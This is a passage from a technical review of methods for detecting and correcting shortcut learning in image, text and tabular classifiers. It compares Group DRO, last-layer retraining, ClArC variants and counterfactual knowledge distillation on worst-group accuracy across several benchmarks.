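$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{standard model})}.$$

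$K$ is high when reweighting the groups makes the worst group's labels much more probable, which means the shortcut was a large part of the problem. $K$ was 2.39 for the celebrity portraits and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the worst group's predictions worse. A method's poor result on NICO++ is therefore weak evidence of how well it removes shortcuts. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. In their test of three selection strategies, this one gave the best result on five of eight datasets.

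In one comparison, simple resampling beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets, but by less than one point on three of them. Both methods use group labels, so a developer who has the labels may lose little by choosing the simpler method.

Experiments by Fazla and Hashemi support the same conclusion. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on Waterbirds, coloured digits, MetaShift and the car images of UrbanCars-B. Fazla and Hashemi took the figures marked with an asterisk from other papers, so those comparisons are less exact.

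| Training | Group labels | Birds | Digits | MetaShift | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, classes balanced | None | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Standard, groups balanced | Training and validation | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4* | 58.7* | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| Standard, random 10% of the data | None | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Standard, selected 10% of the data | None | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

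On the digits and MetaShift, Group DRO's advantage over class-balanced standard training was smaller than the variation between runs. Balancing the groups did better than Group DRO on every dataset except Waterbirds.

The last row is Fazla and Hashemi's own method, which selects a small training set and then uses standard training. It first trains a network that gives more and more weight to the examples that are easy for it, so that it specialises in the shortcut. A second network then learns what the first one fails to capture. The method keeps examples that are hard for the first network and chooses the rest by how hard they are for the second. A random tenth of the data gave much worse results, so the selection matters. But a random tenth with balanced groups, which requires group labels, did about as well on the birds (92.7%) and the cars (84.0%), so balance may account for most of the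 gain on those datasets. The small training set also reduced average accuracy on the birds, which was 92.8%, compared with 98.0% for class-balanced training on all the data.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because those groups are more complex for the network.

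### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

These methods don't require a person to inspect the trained model, so a developer can run them automatically, even on networks that nobody can interpret. But someone usually has to know about the shortcut already to choose an alteration or define the groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) points out that if the data contains a second, unknown shortcut, the classifier becomes robust only to the known one.

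Suppose 95% of the smiling faces in every watermark group have a bright background and 95% of the serious faces have a dark one. A developer who knows only about the watermark defines four groups by smile and watermark and trains with Group DRO. A classifier that now relies on the background instead will be right 95% of the time in each group. Its worst-group accuracy of 95% correctly shows that it no longer depends on the watermark, but doesn't reveal that it depends on the background. To detect this new bug, the developer would need groups defined by background, or an explanation that drew their attention to the background.

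Just Train Twice produces a list of the examples that the first network got wrong, which a person could use for this purpose. In the original watermark example, anyone who looked through the 20 faces would see that the smiling ones have no watermark and the serious ones do. Real lists are less clear. On Waterbirds, only 19% of the misclassified images showed waterbirds on land. The method also does not require anyone to look at the misclassified images.

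## Comparing the methods on the same faulty models

For many of the gains described so far, the researchers who proposed the method also trained the baseline. These baselines differ widely, as the results on Waterbirds showed. A fair comparison has to apply every method to the same faulty network, and Delzer and Bender did this for image classifiers. They trained one biased network per dataset and applied five methods to identical copies of it. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO use no explanations, while the other three methods do. P-ClArC projects out a concept vector, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity along it, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds redrawn images that a teacher has checked.

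### Nine biased networks

All the networks were ResNet-18s, a small standard design. Delzer and Bender trained them from random weights for up to 300 epochs and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, as a developer unaware of the shortcut would. Squares, Smiling, Blond and Camelyon17 each came in the symmetric and asymmetric versions described earlier, with 800 training images. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles, the ninth case, kept its natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group. The test sets had 1,600 to 20,260 images, except for the Follicles set, which had about 150.

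Seven of the nine networks classified every training image correctly, including those in the minority groups. On new images, their worst-group accuracy was between 1.0% and 42.1%.

### Results with true group labels

In the main experiment, every method except CFKD received the true group labels. The first table gives average group accuracy in percent, and the second gives worst-group accuracy.

| Average group accuracy | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
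|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
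| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

| Worst-group accuracy | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
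| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
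| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean of the nine | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where CFKD came first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three. On hair colour, for example, RR-ClArC hardly changed average group accuracy but raised worst-group accuracy by 18 and 26 points.

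The explanation-based methods did better overall, but this is less clear for P-ClArC. Its lead over Group DRO comes from Squares and symmetric Smiling. In the other six cases, the two methods' average group accuracies differ by at most 2.6 points, and Group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy is slightly higher.

CFKD did worst on the tissue samples. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked for the cause in the counterfactuals. Some changed the cells and others changed the tint, and the changes looked targeted rather than random. They couldn't tell what was wrong without a pathologist's knowledge, and generating new counterfactuals for many settings would have taken too long.

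#### Why last-layer retraining did so little

Last-layer retraining needs a balanced set of images. With eight images in the smallest group, that set had only 32, and most of the networks already classified all of them correctly. The loss was therefore close to zero, and retraining barely changed the weights. On Follicles, the balanced set had 372 images. The network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and retraining raised average group accuracy by 10 points.

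Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct a simple shortcut such as background brightness. Their CFKD result is evidence against this, because CFKD also updated only the last layer and still raised accuracy on symmetric Squares from 51.1% to 94.5%. The information about the small square must therefore have reached the last layer, so the shortage of suitable images is a better explanation.

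Plots of the networks' decisions on Squares show the same difference. The uncorrected network's class boundary depended almost entirely on the background, and last-layer retraining barely changed it. Group DRO corrected the predictions for about half of the minority images but made the boundary irregular and misclassified some majority images. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC avoided these errors on majority images, and CFKD's boundary was close to ideal.

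### Results with SpRAy's group labels

Developers rarely have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases. The table shows average group accuracy with these labels, followed by the change from the result with true labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
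|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 86.8 (+7.2) | 76.1 (−2.5) | 64.2 (+2.9) | 52.1 (0.0) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 90.4 (−2.0) | 76.2 (−9.0) | 76.8 (−0.3) | 68.8 (−5.1) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.0 (−11.7) | 64.6 (−1.3) | 59.6 (+3.3) | 54.0 (−3.5) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.8 (+0.7) | 76.5 (−5.0) | 77.0 (−4.0) | 77.5 (−4.3) |
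| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 68.8 (−11.0) | 78.3 (+1.7) | 73.5 (−5.7) | 76.1 (−6.6) |

CFKD doesn't use group labels, so its results stayed the same, but most of the other results got worse. RR-ClArC lost more than 11 points on Smiling and left the Follicles network worse than before correction. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy slightly but lowered worst-group accuracy to between 32.2% and 38.6%.

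Wrong labels can't explain all of these changes. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose by 7.2 points. Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to how they chose the final version of each corrected network.

### Choosing a model with two validation images per group

For each method, the developer must choose settings such as the layer for a concept vector or the number of epochs. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. Overall validation accuracy favours networks that use the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender used average group accuracy for all the methods that had group labels. This removes the preference for the shortcut, but it gives a few images far more weight than the rest. Classifying one more image correctly raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points if the image is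 in a minority group of two, but by only about 0.26 points if it is in a majority group of 98.

A large search can therefore select a network that did well only by chance. P-ClArC has 13 possible layers, two possible classes and two kinds of concept vector, or 52 combinations. Suppose all 52 resulting networks do no better than a coin toss on the minority groups of a symmetric dataset. Each has a 1/16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If their errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one network did so. A network with a true accuracy of 80% in those groups would get all four right only 41% of the time. Real networks from one search tend to make similar errors, so the risk is smaller than this calculation suggests, but a larger search still increases it.

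On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC had its highest validation score with the projection after layer 1, but its highest test score with the projection after layer 6. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC network reached 76.6% on the test set. A version that differed only in the kind of concept vector reached 81.1%, which would have moved P-ClArC from last place to third.

RR-ClArC has even more settings, including a penalty strength that ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. In several cases, Delzer and Bender took the 20 RR-ClArC networks with the best validation scores and compared their test scores. On Squares, networks with higher validation scores mostly had higher test scores. This was not true on Smiling with SpRAy's labels, where the network in twelfth place would have done about as well as the best one with true labels, so choosing by validation score missed a good repair. On Follicles with SpRAy's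 labels, choosing by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining have few settings, so their searches produced fewer candidates that scored well by chance. CFKD avoided the two-image problem by choosing the number of epochs based on feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. Its other settings mostly stayed at their defaults.

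Earlier papers often used hundreds of minority images for validation, which makes selection much easier. A developer with scarce data might do better to move minority images from the training set to the validation set, but with ten in total, this would leave even fewer for the correction.

### Running costs

| Method | Training needed for the correction | Settings to search |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | A few epochs | None beyond those of ordinary training |
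| Group DRO | Several hundred epochs, sometimes over 1,000; at most two hours | Mainly weight decay |
| P-ClArC | At most 25 epochs, typically one to two minutes | Layer, class, kind of concept vector |
| RR-ClArC | Over 200 epochs in some cases, each 10–100% slower than standard training | The same, plus the strength and form of the penalty |
| CFKD | A diffusion model, four counterfactuals per image, then up to 20 epochs | Many, mostly left at their defaults |

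These times are for a single run. RR-ClArC takes longer in practice because the best settings for one dataset often failed on another, even when the two were versions of the same dataset, so each case needed its own search for settings.

CFKD required the most resources, even though Delzer and Bender ran only one round of it. At the speed given earlier for the same generator, 0.02 counterfactuals per second, generating four for each of 1,000 images would take about 56 hours on one graphics processor. A human teacher would also have to judge all 4,000.

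### Limits of the comparison

All five methods started from a network that had already learned the shortcut. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it puts Group DRO at a disadvantage, because Sagawa and colleagues use it from the start of training, with strong regularisation. Most of the networks in this comparison had already memorised the minority groups, which left little loss for Group DRO to reduce. The study therefore doesn't test whether any of the five methods would have prevented the bugs.

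Last-layer retraining had a similar disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images. Holding some back would have left every network with fewer minority images to train on, and giving extra images to one method would have been unfair to the others.

CFKD, however, had a teacher that a developer would not have, an oracle network trained on data with equal groups. The other methods had true group labels but no access to what such a network had learned. Both researchers also had a stake in CFKD, since Bender helped develop it and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. They reported its failure on Camelyon17, and they searched more thoroughly for good settings for ClArC than for CFKD. Even so, a test by an independent team with human teachers would be much stronger evidence.

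Delzer and Bender trained only one biased network per dataset, so the tables don't show how much the results would vary between networks. Differences of a few points mean little, especially on Follicles, where four of the five methods have the same worst-group accuracy.

Every task had two classes and one intended shortcut, and the ranking of the methods might change with several shortcuts. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) warns that a network may compensate for losing one shortcut by relying more on another. CFKD could in principle handle several at once, because its generator makes different changes to the same image, but this study didn't test that.

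### Other comparisons on images

The October 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues adds diffusion augmentation, the unguided redrawing described earlier, to the comparison. The table gives average group accuracy in percent for the symmetric datasets and Follicles. It includes the last-layer retraining results from both papers.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Diffusion augmentation | Group DRO | Last layer, 2025 | Last layer, 2026 |
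|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 73.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 63.2 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Group DRO did better than diffusion augmentation on every dataset except Smiling, though it also had group labels. The scores for Group DRO, P-ClArC and CFKD are the same in both papers, so the earlier paper doesn't independently confirm the later one. The scores for last-layer retraining differ by up to 9.4 points between the papers, and the scores for the uncorrected Follicles networks also differ (65.9% and 72.5%). On Blond, last-layer retraining would rank second with its earlier score, but it ranks behind P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with its later one.

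Bender and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With more images, last-layer retraining and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD but remained behind it. CFKD's advantage was also smaller for networks that started from better features. On Camelyon17, CFKD beat last-layer retraining by 6.8 points when the network started from random weights. For UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, the lead was 2.3 points with fine-tuning and 1.6 without.

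P-ClArC improved average group accuracy in all nine of Delzer and Bender's cases, but it severely harmed the models in Yang and colleagues' experiments. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy on clean images of the affected class from 81.3% to 8.3%. Delzer and Bender searched for the best layer and fine-tuned the network after the projection, which might explain the difference.

Enouen and Galhotra tested concept bottleneck models on a harder set of skin lesions with 128 groups, using a language model to choose the concepts to remove. AUC was 0.39 for the original model, 0.42 after deletion, 0.38 after ordinary retraining and 0.58 with CBDebug. CBDebug did best, but 0.58 is not far above chance (0.50).

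Few studies compare the same idea during and after training. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) does so for chest X-rays, where a chest drain is a shortcut for a collapsed lung. A standard classifier learns how common the condition is among patients with and without a drain, which makes it overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Kina and Petersen even out this difference either with a regulariser during training or by recalibrating the finished classifier. Both versions clearly beat all the baselines, including on classifiers built on a frozen pretrained network, so correction after training was a serious alternative to prevention for this shortcut.

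### Text and tables

Few comparable studies cover text. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* covers both images and text, but its baselines are robust training and resampling methods that use no explanations. The closest counterpart to Delzer and Bender's study is *UNMASK*, which tests several corrections on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Most of these corrections use groups defined by the text patterns its program found.

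The table gives, as percentages, worst-group accuracy for toxic comment detection and accuracy on HANS for natural language inference. HANS is a test set in which overlapping words are a misleading cue. A product of experts trains a small model on the shortcut alone and gives less weight to examples that this model predicts confidently. SCER is the embedding regularisation method just mentioned.

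| Correction | Comments, BERT | Comments, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8 | 72.1 | ineffective |
| SCER | 67.1 | 67.6 | 59.6 |
| Product of experts | 66.0 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Product of experts, reweighted | 64.7 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
| LEACE | 65.4 | 64.6 | ineffective |

Last-layer retraining worked best on comments but didn't help on inference, where the reweighted product of experts did best. According to *UNMASK*, it failed on inference because a new final layer can't reweight sentence patterns spread over three classes. The good result on comments also fits the earlier explanation of why the method failed on images, since the comments provide about 269,000 training examples and the images only 800.

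LEACE, which projects shortcut directions out of the activations much as P-ClArC does, helped on the comments task but lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on the inference task by about 15 points. None of the methods in the table penalises attributions or uses a teacher as CFKD does, so the table can't show whether those approaches would also work best on text.

The source of the group labels also mattered. With BERT and last-layer retraining, groups based on single words that correlate with the label gave 64.8% on comments, and filtering those words statistically raised this to 68.2%. The groups from *UNMASK* gave 71.8%, about as good as the 70.1% Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with hand-labelled groups. With a product of experts, however, the single-word groups did better than those from *UNMASK* (69.3% compared with 66.0%), so the best groups may depend on the correction method.

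No study appears to have applied a similar range of corrections to the same faulty tabular classifier. The tabular experiments described earlier each test one kind of repair, such as editing a curve or penalising the flower columns in the tumour data. Last-layer retraining, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also can't be applied to a decision tree, which has no final linear layer or activations. Delzer and Bender say it is uncertain whether their results extend to text or tables.

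## When correction after training is enough

Whether a developer can repair a finished classifier depends on what it learned besides the shortcut, and researchers disagree about how much classifiers usually learn. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a faulty network has often learned the core features too, but gives them too little weight in its last layer. If they are right, refitting that layer is enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, doubt that the features are good enough for refitting to work. A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it can't separate a core feature from a shortcut if earlier layers have mixed the two.

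### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining treats a network as a set of layers that turn an input $x$ into features $h(x)$, followed by one linear layer that turns the features into a prediction. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
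3. Discard the last layer and compute $h(x)$ for these examples, leaving the other layers unchanged.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the features by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten different random draws and average the weights.

With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and $m$ balanced examples, the fourth step minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\big(1+e^{-y_j(w^\top h(x_j)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|.$$

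The last term sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. The table gives the results in percent. Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
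| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Celebrity portraits (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Natural language inference | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Refitting came close to Group DRO in worst-group accuracy, except on language inference, where it was three points lower. Unlike Group DRO, refitting needs group labels only for the held-out examples.

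Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned to recognise birds. They trained one on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether Group DRO learns better features than standard training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% and 90%, respectively. On all six of their image and text datasets, robust training was at most one or two points better than standard training after refitting. Refitting did not improve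 the best Group DRO networks, so their last layers were apparently already close to optimal. For these tasks, the main benefit of robust training was a better last layer, which a developer can also fit after standard training.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this view in a small two-layer network. In its experiments with a constant correlation, separate parts of the network learned the core feature and the shortcut, so refitting could work by giving more weight to the part that learned the core feature.

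#### How much comes from pretraining

Most of these networks were pretrained on a large general dataset before being trained on the faulty one. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer, without training its features on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they also trained the features on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence about whether a network can learn core features from data with a shortcut, because the network had already learned to recognise birds. Networks trained from random weights did not give competitive results on Waterbirds or on satellite images, even after refitting.

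This may also help explain why last-layer retraining did so little in Delzer and Bender's comparison, where the networks started from random weights and had only 800 training images.

### Evidence that the features are mixed

Le and colleagues repeated the procedure on photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The group "malignant with patch" was empty, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant lesions for refitting and 479 for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

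| Group | Standard training | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The network missed far fewer cancers, but its error rate on benign lesions without a patch rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. Part of this change may be due to class balance rather than patches. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the refitting images, and raising the share of malignant images makes a classifier predict "malignant" more often.

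The last row suggests that the repair data also created a new shortcut. If the network now ignored patches, it should do about equally well on malignant lesions with and without them, but the two figures differ by 13 points. All the patches on malignant lesions were pasted, while those on benign lesions were real, so the new last layer may have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer.

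Le and colleagues also looked at heatmaps for single neurons. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, as Kirichenko and colleagues would expect. But refitting also kept neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. This is direct evidence that single neurons can mix the two features, although Le and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

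Two newer studies measure the mixing without relying on heatmaps. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some layers of each network on data with a shortcut and the rest on clean data. One ResNet-18 had a test error of 2.1% on bird images after clean training and 18.2% after training with misleading backgrounds. The last layer accounted for 67% of the increase, so training only that layer on clean data would still leave about five of the 16 extra points of error. Across three datasets and four network designs, the last layer's share ranged from 67% to 88% when the shortcut was strong. Refitting the last layer is therefore a good place to start, but it leaves part of the damage in earlier layers.

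Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced some of that damage to a specific operation. They used pictures with a digit (the shortcut) in one half and an object (the core feature) in the other. To measure reliance on each half, they swapped it for the same half of another picture and recorded how much the output changed. If swapping the object changes the output by 6 and swapping the digit changes it by 2, the object's share is 6/(6 + 2) = 75%. The object's average share was 69.9% after standard training, 81.6% after last-layer retraining and 95.6% for a network trained without the shortcut.

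The problem was average pooling, which many image networks use just before the last layer. Suppose one channel has the value 4 where the digit is and 2 where the object is. In another picture, these values are reversed. Both average to 3, so the last layer receives the same value for both pictures, even though the previous layer's outputs differ. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module that learns which locations to weight, and trained it together with a new last layer on balanced data. The core feature's share rose to 95.2%.

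The result is evidence against last-layer retraining, but not against correction after training in general, because all the earlier layers stayed frozen. The attention module had no advantage on coloured digits, where the shortcut and the core feature occupy the same pixels.

The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Refitting the last layer works well when the network is pretrained and there are enough balanced examples. It removes less of the shortcut when the network learned its features only from the faulty data, so a developer may also have to correct an earlier layer.

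### Reading the core feature from the activations

A repair to a finished network can use only the information that the network has kept. A developer can test whether the network has kept the information needed by fitting a linear classifier to its activations on balanced data and measuring the classifier's worst-group accuracy on other balanced examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied this test to pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in the top half and the core feature in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. If the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a linear classifier could still identify the core feature from the activations with high accuracy. This failed for cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than digits. When the top digit matched the label in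 only 99% of the training images, the classifier could identify the vehicles too.

A low score doesn't prove that the core feature is missing. The balanced set may be too small, as it probably was for Delzer and Bender's images of squares, or the feature may be easier to read from an earlier layer, as in Chew and Wang's experiment. A developer should try more data and earlier layers before retraining the whole network.

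Retraining the whole network sometimes achieves much more than refitting its last layer. Image networks tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape. An ordinary ImageNet network followed shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on pictures whose original texture had been replaced by style transfer. A network trained on those pictures from the start reached 81.4%, although it was less accurate than the refitted network on ordinary photographs (60.3% compared with 65.1%).

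### Knowing the shortcut and separating it

The training data can't always show which feature is the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that two causal models can produce the same training distribution even though a different feature will remain reliable in each. Someone has to supply the missing information, for example through group labels, data from several sources or a judgement about an explanation.

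Knowing the shortcut is still not enough if the repair can't isolate it. The concept vector described earlier, which encoded both rounded corners and a blue stole, failed for this reason. A simple check is to apply the repair to inputs without the shortcut. If their predictions change more than slightly, the repair has also altered something else.

### Having examples to check the repair

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that refitting helps even when the held-out data is as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for training and refitting. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after refitting was close to that of a whole network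 trained on data with the same balance, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and toxic comments. For these pretrained networks, the balance of the data mattered more than whether it trained every layer or only the last.

The developer needs further examples to measure the effect of a correction. If a classifier is right 80% of the time in some group, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ examples from that group is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$, which is four percentage points for 100 examples and eight for 25.

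Even a large check covers only groups that someone has defined. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that researchers often evaluate repairs as if they knew all the relevant groups in the validation set. Synthetic examples can also mislead, as the pasted patches suggest, so it is safer to test on some real examples, even if the repair used edited ones.

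### What removal can cost

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a shortcut can make a model less accurate, even if the shortcut is equally common in every class. They analyse linear models with more parameters than the data can determine, and use a small example to show how this happens.

Suppose a model must predict $x_1 + x_2$, and a column $s$ that is irrelevant to the task happens to equal $x_1 + x_2$ too. The only training example has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $s$ and the target are both 1. The linear model that fits this example with the smallest weights puts 0.5 on $x_1$ and 0.5 on $s$. For a new example with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, it predicts 0.5 instead of 1. Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 1 on $x_1$ and predicts 0. Removing $s$ doubles the error because $s$ carried some information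 about $x_2$, which was 0 in the only training example.

If $s$ were $x_1 - x_2$, the model with $s$ would predict −0.5, and removing the column would reduce the error from 1.5 to 1. Removal can therefore help one group and harm another. Khani and Liang found similar effects in nonlinear models for toxic comments and celebrity portraits. They also report that robust self-training can remove a shortcut without lowering overall accuracy. In self-training, a model learns partly from predicted labels for unlabelled data.

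Overall accuracy can fall even when a repair works, because the shortcut helped on data from the original source. A fall in accuracy on examples without the shortcut is more worrying. In that case, the developer can use a weaker correction or find more data on the core feature.

### Empty groups

When the minority groups are empty, Group DRO, resampling and last-layer retraining have nothing to reweight.

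The developer then needs new data but may not need to retrain the whole network. The bird classifier trained without any exceptions to the shortcut still recognised birds on grey backgrounds, so refitting its last layer on a small balanced set could be enough. The network trained on the vehicle pictures needs retraining as well, because the perfect shortcut kept it from learning the core feature well enough.

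New examples can come from another hospital or photo agency, from people who rewrite texts, or from a generator, as in counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). For the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia table, they would have to come from hospitals that treat such patients differently. Without such records, a doctor has to decide what the model should predict for these patients.

### Several shortcuts at once

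*Peel, Don't Whack* also discusses what Li and colleagues (2023) called the Whac-A-Mole effect, in which repairing one shortcut makes the classifier rely more on another. Suppose a smile classifier adds weighted scores for the mouth, the watermark and the background, and all three scores agree throughout the training data. If the weights must total 6, training with weight decay gives each score a weight of 2. If a developer then fixes the watermark's weight at zero and retrains, the mouth and the background each get a weight of 3.

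| Smiling face on which | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark misleads | 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Only the background misleads | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

The repair works for the watermark, but predictions for faces with a misleading background go from correct to undecided. A test that varies only the watermark would miss this.

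Real shortcuts may interact in less predictable ways. *MiMu* (2025), which studies image and text transformers, suggests that combining a strong and a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on the strong one. It leaves the general effect of such interactions open.

Balancing the data for all the known shortcuts at once avoids the problem in the table, but it needs many more examples. Two classes and $k$ shortcuts with two values each give $2^{k+1}$ groups. Suppose 500 of 1,000 faces are smiling, and two shortcuts each fail independently on 2% of the smiling faces. The expected number on which both fail is 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2, so that group will usually be empty.

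When a balanced set exists, correction after training can handle several shortcuts. On UrbanCars, where several cues predict the type of car, Chew and Wang raised accuracy on minority groups from 73.0% to 87.1% by refitting the last layer. To find shortcuts that nobody has identified, the developer has to explain the corrected model again and check what it now relies on.

### Shortcuts inherited from a shared model

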